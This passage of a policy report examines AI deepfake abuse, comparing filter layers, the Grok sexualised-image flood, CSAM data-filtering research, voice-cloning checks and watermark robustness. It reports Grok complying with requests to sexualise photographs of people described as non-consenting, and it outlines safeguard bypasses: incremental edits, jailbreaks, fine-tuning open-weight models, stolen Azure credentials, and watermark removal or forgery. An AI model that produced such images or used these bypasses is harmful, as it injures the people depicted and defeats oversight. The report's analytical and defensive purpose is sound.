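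Some of those mistakes could block valuable political speech. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, includes three examples of such speech. Journalists in Venezuela used AI avatars to present the news to avoid government retribution. A candidate in California who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to speak to voters. A local news outlet in Arizona made deepfakes to teach its audience about manipulated video. A filter that refused every request involving politics or a real person's voice would have blocked some of these uses.

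Marks can also expose the people who make the content. According to the Center for Data Innovation, California's law requires a hidden mark with the time of creation and a unique identifier. The identifier belongs to the file and does not name anyone. But if the developer records which account made each file, a government or a hacker who obtained those records could find the user, which could be dangerous for the Venezuelan journalists. A mark can warn viewers that a picture is synthetic without such an identifier, but investigators would want one to help them trace abusers, and it could be used to trace dissidents in the same way.

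The current dispute is mostly about text. In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, announced that its future models would watermark their writing to comply with EU law. The model slightly favours certain words, and software that knows the pattern can detect it in a long enough passage. In Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), Mike Masnick has no sympathy for people who wanted to cheat, but he worries about writers who use AI to check or edit a draft. He argues that the watermark shows only whether AI was used, not how, and that people hostile to AI will use it to make false accusations. In *Watermarks are not the solution* (2026), Earp argues that even a perfect detector would be a poor guide to how much of the thinking in an academic paper was human.

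In *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know*, an article for IBM, Bergmann (2026) replies that the "scarlet letter" fear misunderstands the method. The strength of the watermark may indicate how much of a passage came from Claude, so the result need not be a simple yes or no. This answers the technical point, but Masnick fears what an angry reader or a suspicious teacher will do with the result, and a more precise score may not make them more careful.

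People may also draw the wrong conclusion from a missing label. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, notes that watermarks cover some AI images and authenticity records cover some camera images, but most pictures online will have neither. Suppose a feed contains 1,000 pictures, of which 180 are honest AI images and 20 are AI images made to deceive. Labels appear on 162 of the honest AI images but only two of the deceptive ones, because deceivers choose tools that add no marks. Deceptive images make up 2% of the whole feed but about 2.2% of the unlabelled pictures (18 of 836), so a viewer would be wrong to trust a picture more because it has no label.

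Unlabelled pictures are more likely to be deceptive than pictures overall whenever labels reach a smaller share of deceptive pictures than of all pictures. Here, the shares are 10% and 16.4%. If labels reached half of the deceptive pictures instead, only 1.2% of unlabelled pictures would be deceptive, and it would be reasonable to trust them a little more.

One solution is to mark real content too. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), describes the state's plan as labelling all AI content "fake", labelling much real content "real", and displaying both labels prominently. But this increases the risk of false confidence in content marked as genuine, which Ziv (2026) warns about in the TIME article *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*. A record can correctly show that a photograph came from a camera even if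 the caption gives the wrong country or year.

These drawbacks are easier to justify if the measures prevent a great deal of deception. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that in politics they prevent little, because political deception barely depends on AI. After examining 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections, they concluded that people could have made the deceptive content cheaply without it. An impersonator could have recorded the fake call in which "Joe Biden" told New Hampshire voters to stay at home. Someone using ordinary editing cut the word "not" from a speech by the Indian politician Rahul Gandhi, making him appear to predict his opponent's victory.

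On this view, the hard part is getting people to see a fake and want to believe it. AI does not make distribution cheaper, and partisans readily accept even crude fakes that suit them. Kapoor and Narayanan say their analysis may apply best to polarised, close contests, and they exclude sexual images, child abuse material and scams from it. Masnick's broader claim that deepfakes "aren't really much of a problem" is hard to defend once those harms are included.

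The companies can reply that a voice-cloning tool lets someone deceive people without hiring an impersonator who might later talk. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers another explanation for why deceptive political deepfakes have been less common than people feared. It argues that political consultants, influencers and other creators often make their use of AI obvious because they fear legal trouble and reputational damage. If so, marks that identify content as AI-generated might help by making it riskier to hide the use of AI, though only for people whose tools add them.

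### Where the two sides make different predictions

Part of this dispute is about values. No experiment can establish how many innocent requests a company should refuse to stop one fake nude. But much of the dispute is about facts, and the two sides predict different outcomes.

| Question | Supporters of company measures expect | Critics expect |
|---|---|---|
| Do companies keep costly safeguards without a legal duty? | Safeguards stay in place after publicity fades, and new laws change little. | Safeguards weaken between scandals and improve when penalties begin. |
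| What do people do when a popular tool refuses them? | Most give up, and total abuse falls. | They move to nudify apps or open-weight models, and total abuse hardly changes. |
| Does cutting off hosts, advertisements and payments work better? | Operators find new suppliers, so filters on popular tools remain necessary. | Nudify apps lose customers and do not fully recover. |
| Whose content do marks and labels reach? | A growing share of deceptive content, as more tools and platforms take part. | Mostly the work of honest users. |
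| What do viewers make of unlabelled content? | They remain cautious, especially if real content carries marks too. | They trust it more than they should. |
| Does AI make political deception more effective? | Yes, increasingly, as fakes become cheaper and more convincing. | No, because cheap edits work as well on people who want to believe them. |

Researchers can test the first prediction by comparing what companies did before and after 2 August 2026, when the Californian and European marking duties start. Ideally, they would also include countries with no such duty, but that comparison may be hard to make. Earp notes that Anthropic will mark text from supported models wherever it offers Claude, including outside Europe.

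## Whether safety filters stop abusive content from being made

How people respond to a refusal matters only if popular tools refuse abusive requests. Developers can add safeguards at six points, from the pictures used to train a model to the user's account. Some developers use most of them. Around New Year 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok produced large numbers of sexualised pictures on X. The gaps in xAI's safeguards were so wide that most users did not have to bypass any.

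### Six points at which a tool can refuse

Suppose the man with his colleague's photograph uploads it to an ordinary chatbot and asks to see her in a bikini. The first layer of protection is the choice of training data, from which the developer could leave out sexual images or images of children. This does little against his request, because a model that can draw ordinary beach scenes can also draw someone in a bikini.

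The second layer is refusal training. The developer shows the model many examples of requests it should decline, and corrects it when it complies, until it declines similar requests. In a chatbot, the language model that reads the man's message can then decline to pass it to the image generator.

The third layer is separate software that checks the prompt. Simple versions block listed words, while better ones score the meaning of the whole conversation. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) found that users often sexualise a picture through small edits to clothing, pose or background. A filter that checks each message separately may allow every one of these edits.

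The fourth layer checks the uploaded photograph. Software can compare it with fingerprints of known abuse material, estimate whether the person is a child, or recognise a celebrity, but it cannot determine whether the colleague agreed to the edit. The fifth layer, a classifier that examines the finished picture, cannot determine this either. It can recognise nudity, but a picture of a woman in a bikini is ordinary, and only her lack of consent makes this one abusive. To stop the man, a developer therefore has to refuse nearly everyone who asks for such an edit to a photograph of a real person, including people editing pictures of themselves.

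The last layer is the account ban. It acts on the user rather than the picture, and usually only after some pictures exist.

### Removing children from the training data

Cleaning the training data looks like the most robust of these safeguards. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tests how well it works.

Removing known CSAM from training data is not enough, because image generators can combine things that appear only separately in that data. A model trained on pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to combine the two. The child-safety groups Thorn and All Tech Is Human therefore recommend removing images of children from any training set that contains adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow the groups' recommendations.

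The first difficulty in removing images of children from training data is finding them. Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 automated detectors, and the best found 94% of the images that showed a child. In a training set of billions of images, missing 6% of those that show a child would leave millions in the set.

The researchers then trained image generators from scratch on two public collections, with and without filtering, and asked people to judge the results. They couldn't use abuse material for legal and ethical reasons, so they used pictures of a child wearing glasses as a substitute for the forbidden content. Like nudity, glasses change how a person looks and can make age harder to judge.

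To measure security, Creţu and colleagues counted attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability *r*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

A model is harder to abuse if a user needs more attempts, *n*, to be almost certain of at least one success. After filtering, *n* was still at most 12. For example, a user whose attempts each work only 22% of the time has a 95% chance of at least one success in 12 tries. Filtering had some effect, since the children in the pictures looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models, but it was not much of an obstacle for someone willing to spend a few minutes typing.

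The result was worse for open-weight models, because a user who can retrain the model can undo almost all of the protection. Creţu and colleagues showed that this can work even when the original training data contained no images of children. They conclude that current methods of removing images of children from training data give limited protection to models that stay on a company's servers and none to models that anyone can download.

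The experiment has two limitations. First, the models were small, although Creţu and colleagues argue that with larger training sets, more images of children would slip through the filter and make abuse easier. Second, glasses are common in images, whereas a developer could remove explicit images as well as images of children. But Stability AI trained its Stable Diffusion 2 models on data without the most explicit images, and researchers still got sexual content out of them. An earlier team removed every person from the training data and then could not generate a picture of anyone. That approach is secure, but few customers would want an image generator that cannot draw people.

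### What a stricter filter costs

The later layers involve the same trade-off. A prompt filter typically scores each request and blocks those above a threshold that the developer chooses. Suppose an image generator receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are abusive. At a lenient setting, the filter blocks 800 of the abusive requests and 0.5% of the innocent ones, or 4,995. At a strict setting, it blocks 950 abusive requests and 5% of the innocent ones, or 49,950. The stricter setting therefore blocks 150 more abusive requests and almost 45,000 more innocent ones, about 300 for each additional abusive request.

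Three hundred mistaken refusals may be acceptable to stop one sexual image of a child, but they seem far too many to stop a caricature of a prime minister. A developer that uses one threshold for all content will therefore be too lax about sexual images of children or too strict about political caricatures.

The drawbacks can be severe, as they were for the detectors that Creţu and colleagues tested. The error rates on their larger test set are roughly as follows.

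| What the best detector of each type examined | Child images missed, of 1,675 | Other images wrongly flagged, of 8,262 |
|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 690 | 487 |
| Image only | 203 | 901 |
| Image and caption | 102 | 2,892 |

When a filter checks the caption as well as the image, it finds about 100 more children but wrongly discards about 2,000 more pictures without children. Models trained on the filtered data had trouble drawing a playground and were less likely to show young women when asked for a "woman" or a "mother".

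Commercial tools sometimes refuse harmless requests. *OVERT* (Cheng et al., 2025) tested leading image generators on several thousand harmless prompts that look risky at first glance, and found that they refused such prompts across many subjects. Because the prompts were designed to trigger filters, the results are weak evidence of how often ordinary users are refused, but they do show that the filters react to surface features of a request.

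Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineering manager, began testing the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his own time in December 2023. In March 2024 he wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board that the tool produced violent and sexualised pictures in response to prompts that asked for neither, and that the company had ignored his requests to withdraw it until it had better safeguards. CNBC reproduced some of his results. Within days, it found that Microsoft had blocked several of the phrases in its report, including "pro-choice" and "pro-life". Campaigners on either side of the abortion debate could no longer use those words to make a poster, but other prompts still led to violent pictures, and the fault Jones had described remained. Blocking words is quick, which may be why companies under bad publicity do it, but it can prevent legitimate uses while still letting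 harmful images through.

### Grok in December 2025 and January 2026

xAI had gone the other way and treated sexual content as a feature. In August 2025 it launched a "spicy mode" for adult images on Grok's own website. On X, where Grok has a public account, users learned in December that they could reply to a woman's photograph, ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and have the result appear in the same thread. On 31 December Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an investigation for The New York Times, counted more than 4.4 million Grok images on X over the next nine days, against 311,762 in the nine days before.

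Grok had filters, and according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, it typically refused to make nude images but agreed to show the people in photographs in revealing clothes. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, adds that simple, direct requests worked. The flood of images is therefore poor evidence on whether filters withstand attack, though it does show what happens when a company draws the line at nudity and attaches the tool to a social network.

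X has since given a different account, saying in a November 2026 statement that people had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" (quoted in Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). The statement was about sexual images of minors made with Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator, and some of the people who made them may well have circumvented safeguards. But X's account does not fit the bikini pictures that Grok posted in public.

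The campaign group CCDH was one of two organisations that tried to count Grok's sexualised images on X. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced there in the eleven days from 29 December, and used an AI tool to help classify them. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) were sexualised, and 101 of these appeared to show children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million, that makes about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

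Sampling error hardly affects the first figure. The second is based on only 101 pictures, so with sampling error alone, the true number could plausibly be between about 19,000 and 28,000. The difficulty of judging age from a picture adds further uncertainty.

The definition of a sexualised image matters far more. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH counted any photorealistic person in a sexual pose or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids. A picture like Musk's own would have counted. CCDH did not look at the prompts, so it could not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures of invented people. The 3 million is an estimate of all sexualised images, and the number of non-consensual ones must be lower.

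For The New York Times, Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. This is more consistent with CCDH's result than it first appears, because the Times estimate leaves out men and children, covers two fewer days and is deliberately conservative. It is also useful to have an estimate from a source other than CCDH, a long-standing critic of X that Musk sued in 2023.

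Neither estimate shows whether the women pictured had consented. AI Forensics comes closer, because it found that 95% of the posts calling on Grok in its sample were replies to someone else's post. Even if only one in ten of the 1.8 million pictures showed a real woman who had not consented, that would be 180,000 in nine days. By comparison, MrDeepFakes held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

### What the January limits changed

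The paywall X introduced on 9 January did not cover Grok's standalone app. On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would stop editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothing, and that this limit would apply worldwide. X would block newly generated pictures of the same kind only where they are illegal.

The paywall mainly changed who could make the pictures. According to AI Forensics, verified users went from making 22% of the images to making nearly all of them. AI Forensics objected that X had turned the capability into a paid feature. Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, told Fortune (2026) he was unconvinced that payment details would make abusers easier to trace, because people can easily give false details or use temporary payment methods.

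The share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal attire also fell, from about half in the last week of December to less than 10% by 13–14 January, according to AI Forensics. This is the best evidence that xAI's actions had an effect, because the same group made both measurements. Most of the fall came before the announcement of 14 January. AI Forensics thinks xAI had already begun tightening its filters, but paying customers may instead have asked for different things. A week after the announcement, Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women into leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

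The longest follow-up comes from Fontana and colleagues, who collected about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026. Grok had generated an image in roughly 50,000 of them. An AI model flagged 2,643 in which a user had asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok had complied. After human annotation, the estimate came down to about 1,500, or 3%. (This is also a reason for some caution about counts, such as CCDH's, that lean on AI classification.)

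The 65% and 3% figures don't show a fall, because CCDH counted swimwear in any photorealistic picture, while Fontana and colleagues counted only abuse of real people. They still found about 40 cases a day in only a sample of Grok's activity, and the abuse continued throughout the five weeks. More than four in five of the people targeted appeared to be women, and nearly a quarter were private individuals rather than public figures.

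The limits did much less outside X's public threads. According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, nine Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other to the Grok chatbot and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those 45, the reporters had told it that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. At the end of the month, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests. With samples this small, the drop from 82% to 67% could be due to chance.

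The best excuse for an image filter's failure, that it cannot tell whether someone consented, does not apply to this test, because the reporters wrote that the person had not agreed. Grok made the picture anyway. A prompt check that only read those messages would have caught many of the 45.

Later checks found the same thing. In April, NBC News found dozens of new sexualised AI images of real women on X from the previous month. In June, WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) described hundreds of public links to Grok Imagine creations, dozens of which led to sexualised pictures or videos, including some of the US representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Journalists went looking for such material, so these counts don't show how common it is, but they do show that xAI's January promise had not held across its products. The items WIRED found became unavailable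 after the magazine contacted the companies.

Regulators and courts have not yet decided whether any of this broke the law. Ofcom opened a case against X three days after the paywall. In February it decided that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, and had not yet issued even a provisional finding, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The European Commission announced a separate investigation in January in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

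In November 2026 Virginia and Oregon sued, alleging that Musk's companies deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users. New Mexico followed on 1 December, suing Musk personally as well as the companies. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) quotes the state's claim that Grok made "dozens" of sexualised images of adults and children in New Mexico. If the states can prove these allegations, Grok would be an example of a company choosing not to filter rather than of filters failing.

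### Other image, video and voice tools

The Reuters reporters also gave the same or nearly the same prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three declined every time, usually with a warning about consent. So in January 2026, three of xAI's largest competitors had filters that blocked plain requests of the kind that produced the flood of abusive content on X.

Determined users can sometimes get past the filters. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (July 2026) reported that the security company Mindgard had got both ChatGPT and Grok to produce graphic images, though Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried. The two results are compatible if a filter fails only some of the time, and a user can keep trying until the account is closed.

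The usual test for political deception is to ask a tool to depict something false. In October 2025 NewsGuard asked OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 to illustrate 20 false claims that had circulated online, and got convincing videos for 16 of them. The prompts did not need to name a real person or request anything sexual. One of these videos might show a man at a polling station. To block it, a filter would have to detect that the event never took place, and it would then also block film-makers and satirists, who routinely ask for invented events.

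Voice-cloning software, unlike other AI tools, can check for consent by asking the speaker to read out a sentence agreeing to the clone. In 2025 the American group Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products for safeguards of this kind. Four of them, from ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, let a tester clone a voice from publicly available audio after ticking a box to say they had the right to. The other two, from Descript and Resemble AI, had extra steps that made cloning without permission harder.

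Asking users to tick a box confirming that they have permission to clone a voice does not stop anyone who intends to commit fraud. Requiring the voice's owner to read a sentence aloud would stop many fraudsters, with little inconvenience to honest users, most of whom are cloning their own voice. But it would shut out some of the people who need the technology most, such as the Californian candidate with laryngitis, who could not have read the sentence aloud.

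The six products are a small sample of a fast-changing market, and companies may have changed their checks since. But the finding suggests that the weakness came less from the technology than from developers' reluctance to make customers take an extra step.

### What testers may not test

Public evidence is thinnest for the most serious category of abuse, CSAM. In most countries a researcher who gets a model to produce it commits a crime, whatever the motive. This is why Creţu and colleagues had to use glasses as a stand-in. The Reuters reporters stopped short of asking for full nudity or sex acts, which could have fallen under American laws on intimate imagery even though the photographs were their own.

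Outside tests for the worst content therefore tend to be milder than real abuse, so a tool may pass them and still produce the more severe material. Researchers can instead study what users have already published, as CCDH and AI Forensics did with Grok. This method works for a chatbot that posts in public, but not for chatbots whose conversations are private.

In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether a model can produce CSAM. Testers could then measure this directly instead of relying on a proxy, and could do so before release, when a developer can still change the training data. The tests would be less useful for a model that a user alters after downloading it, because they would not have covered the altered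 version.

### Bans, stolen accounts and Storm-2139

Banning an account doesn't stop someone who can use the tool without logging in. In January, a reporter for The Verge asked Grok to undress photographs of himself, and Grok's website did so without requiring him to log in, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. Without a login requirement, a user Grok had refused could come back.

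xAI has since gone further against one user than a ban. In July 2026 it sued a man it accused of using Grok to turn ordinary photographs into child sexual abuse material, which Maruf, in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*, describes as one of the first such lawsuits by a technology company. Its routine reporting has been less impressive. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives companies' tips about such material in the United States, found more than 90% of xAI's referrals unusable because they lacked key information, Dupré reports. A single lawsuit may frighten some users, but usable tips would let the police find many more of them.

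Microsoft's case against a network it calls Storm-2139 shows how abusers can get round bans by using other people's accounts. The members entered Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service with stolen customer credentials, so banning the account would have punished the customer. They altered what the service would allow and resold access with instructions for making forbidden images, including sexual pictures of celebrities.

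Microsoft sued in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024, and the court let it seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 the company named four alleged developers of the tools, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer the case to law enforcement in the United States and abroad. According to Microsoft, some members began to blame one another in the group's online channels after the seizure.

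The case disrupted one network, and naming people probably deters others more than closing another account would. But it came after filters had failed to stop the pictures from being made. Microsoft also needed investigators, lawyers and a judge to cut off the abusers' access, which a ban does in seconds when abusers use their own accounts.

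## How marks on AI-generated content work and how well they hold up

A developer's filters can't act on a picture once it has left the tool that made it, but the developer can make the picture carry a sign of its origin. Suppose someone uses a popular image generator to make a realistic picture of a flooded polling station, and posts it on election morning to keep people at home. A platform or newspaper could learn that the picture was AI-generated from a signed record attached to the file, a watermark in the pixels, or a fingerprint in the developer's database. Ordinary handling can destroy the signed record, while watermarks and fingerprints survive much more but prove less.

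### Signed records

The C2PA standard describes how to attach a record to a file so that nobody can change it unnoticed. For the polling-station picture, it would work like this:

1. The generator writes a set of claims about the picture, such as that AI made it, with which tool and on what date.
2. It computes a hash of the picture, a short code that comes out differently if anyone alters even one pixel, and puts the hash next to the claims.
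3. The developer signs the claims and the hash together, using a secret key that only the developer holds. The signed package, which C2PA calls a manifest, travels inside the image file.
4. The viewer's software checks that the signature is valid and that the signer is on a list of trusted signers. It then computes the hash again from the picture it has received and compares the result with the hash in the record.

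Software can detect whether someone has rewritten the claims, because the signature no longer matches, or retouched the picture, because the hashes differ. But it cannot tell whether the claims were true when the developer signed them. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a study by Microsoft researchers, that a valid record "is not proof that the content is true". How much viewers should trust the record depends on how much they trust the signer.

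A record can hold a lot of detail, including every later edit if the editing programs also support the standard. But the record is separate from the picture's pixels, so it can be lost. A screenshot copies only the pixels into a new file, and some social networks delete the record when a user uploads the picture.

### Watermarks in pixels

A watermark is part of the picture itself. In a very simple version, the generator uses a secret key to divide an image's million pixels at random into two equal groups. It then makes every pixel in one group one step brighter and every pixel in the other one step darker, on a scale of 256 steps. The change is too small to see, but software with the key can compare the average brightness of the two groups. In an unmarked photograph, the averages might differ by about 0.1 of a step by chance, while in the marked picture they differ by about 2 steps.

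Cropping the picture to a quarter of its area would double the chance variation to about 0.2. A difference of 2 would still stand out if the software could identify which part of the picture remained.

Google's SynthID marks images, audio, video and text. For images, it uses trained AI models instead of a fixed rule like this one. Its detection software also returns a score, so it can miss a real watermark or find one that isn't there. A watermark can hold very little information, often just an identifier for a fuller record on the developer's servers. Detection errors increase when several tools watermark the same picture.

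Developers increasingly use watermarks and signed records together. Since May 2026, OpenAI has added SynthID watermarks to its images alongside signed C2PA records, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*.

### Fingerprint lookups

Computing a fingerprint leaves the picture unchanged. A simple method is to shrink the picture to an eight-by-eight grid, turn it grey, and record whether each square is lighter or darker than average, which gives a code of 64 ones and zeros. A copy in another file format, or at slightly lower quality, gives nearly the same code, so the software compares the code with each one in its database and reports a match if only a few digits differ. A developer could store the code of every picture its generator makes and later check the polling station picture against them.

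Uploaders cannot strip a fingerprint from a file, because the file never contained it. But two different pictures can have similar fingerprints, so somebody has to compare important matches by eye. The developer must therefore keep at least a small copy of every picture, which gets expensive, and video needs fingerprints for many frames as well as the soundtrack. The method also compares whole pictures, so it will usually fail to recognise a face pasted into a different scene. Young and colleagues conclude that fingerprints can give investigators useful leads but cannot establish a picture's origin with confidence.

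The table shows what everyday handling does to each technique. Individual watermarks vary, so those entries describe a robust one.

| What happens to the picture | Signed record | Watermark | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone forwards the original file | Valid | Detectable | Matches |
| A platform deletes the record but leaves the pixels alone | Gone | Detectable | Matches |
| A platform shrinks or recompresses the picture | Gone, or no longer fits the picture | Usually detectable | Usually matches |
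| Someone crops it | Gone or no longer fits, unless the editing program signs a new record | Usually detectable after a small crop | Usually matches after a small crop, often fails after a large one |
| Someone takes a screenshot | Gone | Usually detectable | Usually matches |

### Microsoft's sixty outcomes

The Microsoft researchers spent several months in 2025 working out how much certainty the three techniques could provide together. They started with the best case, where a company makes and signs a picture on its own secure servers, adds a watermark, stores a fingerprint, and keeps databases that connect both to the signed record. They then listed what a checking tool might find after various attacks and errors. The record can be valid, present but no longer matching the picture, or missing. The watermark and the fingerprint each have five possible results, including a failure to reach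 the database.

Young and colleagues listed 60 combinations of these results and gave each a confidence level. The combinations are grouped below by what the checks find.

| What the checks find | Combinations | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The attached record is valid and its hash fits the picture | 16 | High |
| The attached record is missing or no longer fits, but the watermark leads to a stored record whose hash does | 4 | High |
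| The watermark leads to a stored record, but the hash does not fit | 10 | Low |
| The fingerprint matches, but the watermark gives no usable result | 18 | Lowest |
| None of the three gives a usable result | 12 | No claim possible |

The table counts kinds of outcome, some far more common than others, so the 20 high-confidence combinations do not mean that a check will succeed on a third of pictures. Young and colleagues expect most files to give no result until more tools and cameras use C2PA. They did not measure error rates, so the study shows what a checking tool could justifiably conclude, but not how often it would be right in practice.

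All 20 high-confidence outcomes depend on a C2PA hash. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound. Only an exact comparison can show that nobody has changed the picture since the company signed it.

Watermarks are useful because they survive changes to a picture, but this requirement means that under Microsoft's scheme they give high confidence only when the pixels haven't changed. If a platform deletes the record attached to an image but leaves the pixels alone, the watermark leads to the stored record and the hash matches. After a screenshot or recompression, the software may still be able to read the watermark, but the hash no longer matches because the pixels have changed.

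Young and colleagues recommend that tool providers consider showing the public only high-confidence results and leaving weaker signals to forensic investigators. Under that rule, most voters would probably get no result for the polling station image, even if the checking tool had found the generator's watermark, because they would see the image as a screenshot or a recompressed upload.

The researchers have good reason for this caution, because a watermark can survive an edit that changes what the picture means, and someone can forge one onto a genuine photograph. Whether the caution is worth its drawbacks depends on what the viewer wants to know. A newspaper that needs to know whether a picture is exactly what the generator produced needs the hash, but a voter who only wonders whether AI was involved would learn a lot from the watermark alone. Young and colleagues count it as a strength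 of robust watermarks that they can reliably carry a simple notice that content is AI-generated.

### Making real pictures look fake and fake ones real

The study also describes "reversal attacks", which use marks to mislead people. In the first example, the attacker uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photograph. The tool correctly records that AI edited part of the picture, but a crude checker reduces this to "AI-generated", so anyone the photograph embarrasses can dismiss it. The attack requires no forgery. Young and colleagues would counter it by showing viewers the original picture and the area that changed, so that they can judge whether the edit matters.

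In the second attack, which works in the other direction, someone removes the marks from an AI picture and attaches a record that falsely lists a camera as its source. To pass a careful check, the record needs a trusted signer's signature, which an attacker might steal. The checking tool can reject the signature once somebody reports the theft, but until then even a strict tool will present the fake as a photograph.

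A third attack exploits the unsigned information that most cameras write into their files, such as the date. An attacker can change the date and present a picture of an old disaster as news. Checking tools can avoid this by ignoring unsigned information. Part of California's law will make large platforms display any provenance data stored in a widely adopted format. Young and colleagues worry that platforms might then show viewers dates and places that anyone could have altered.

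These invented examples show that the attacks are feasible, but not how common they are. The first seems the most worrying because it needs no stolen key or technical skill. The study cites reporting from Iran on how mere suspicion of AI manipulation helps people dismiss authentic footage.

Attackers can also remove the marks. According to Young and colleagues, novices can remove visible watermarks, and capable attackers such as governments and organised criminals will be able to remove or undermine all three techniques. In a 2024 research competition, the winning team removed invisible watermarks almost completely with little loss of picture quality. California's law requires marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as that is technically feasible, but the researchers think it isn't feasible. The marks can still help, because the person who posts the polling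 station picture may not bother to remove them, and most people who forward it won't be trying to hide its origin.

Microsoft also considered how the techniques might affect 14 kinds of risk, including intimate imagery, child abuse material, harassment and disinformation. It expected them to discourage some abusers and help platforms moderate content, and found that combining several might help more. But for some of the 14 risks, it expected none of the techniques to reduce harm much. Microsoft does not name these risks, but non-consensual intimate imagery is probably one of them, since it can cause harm without deceiving anyone.

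### The identifier in Paint and Photos

Microsoft's best case assumes a secure server, but many people now make AI pictures on their own computers. The owner of a PC can usually change any program on it, including the one that writes and signs the record, so a genuine signature may be attached to false claims. Young and colleagues think conventional offline devices cannot provide high confidence unless their hardware has a protected area that even the owner cannot alter. Phones come closer to this than PCs. Young and colleagues also warn that a watermarking method is easier to reverse-engineer if the watermark is added on the user's device.

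In August 2026 the developer Xusheng Li showed that Paint on Windows 11 adds an invisible watermark to AI-generated images, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Paint and Photos apps add invisible watermark to AI-generated content*. Li examined the files behind Paint's AI features and found that one was much larger than it needed to be to add the visible Copilot logo. Li asked an AI to analyse the file and learned that it also wrote the watermark, which contains a GUID, a globally unique identifier. Microsoft's servers issue this number even when a model on the user's own PC generates the picture.

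As with the unique identifiers that California's law requires, the privacy risk depends on whether the company also records which account made each picture. The watermark's number may have an innocent purpose, since the Microsoft study recommends watermarks with an identifier that links to a signed record. Tom's Hardware says the watermark is there only to identify AI images, and tells readers not to confuse it with GDID, a separate device identifier in Microsoft's telemetry that had recently caused controversy.

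The study's general position on privacy is harder to reconcile with a hidden number. The study calls privacy "a critical component" of provenance legislation, and sees value in including people's identities when they have deliberately chosen this. People who have never heard of the identifier in Paint have made no such choice. Li's analysis of the program cannot show what the servers keep. Microsoft could show this by publishing what it stores with each number, for how long, and who can ask for it.

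### Watermarks in text

The best recent detection figures are for text, where watermarking is hardest. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates the probability of each possible next token, then picks one partly at random. A text watermark replaces the random part with a choice that looks random but depends on a secret key.

SynthID watermarks text by choosing each token through a knockout tournament. The software draws several candidate tokens according to their probabilities, and the same token can be drawn more than once. In each round, a key determines the candidates' scores, and the higher-scoring candidate in each pair advances. The last one left goes into the text. A detector with the same key scores all the tokens in a passage and reports a watermark if the scores are higher overall than chance would explain.

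This works badly when the next word is obvious. A token with a 94% probability will fill nearly every place in the tournament and win whatever its score, as the research blog Blopig explains in *Claude now watermarks its text*. *EntroBench*, by Qin, Tu and colleagues, compared eight text watermarks on seven tasks with three levels of predictability, and found that the methods struggled to perform consistently across the levels.

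The effect of length is easier to see with a simpler method, the "green list", which Stellman (2026) covers in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. In one version, the key marks half of the vocabulary as green at every step, and the model leans towards green tokens. A person who doesn't have the key will write text that is about half green. In 200 tokens that means about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of

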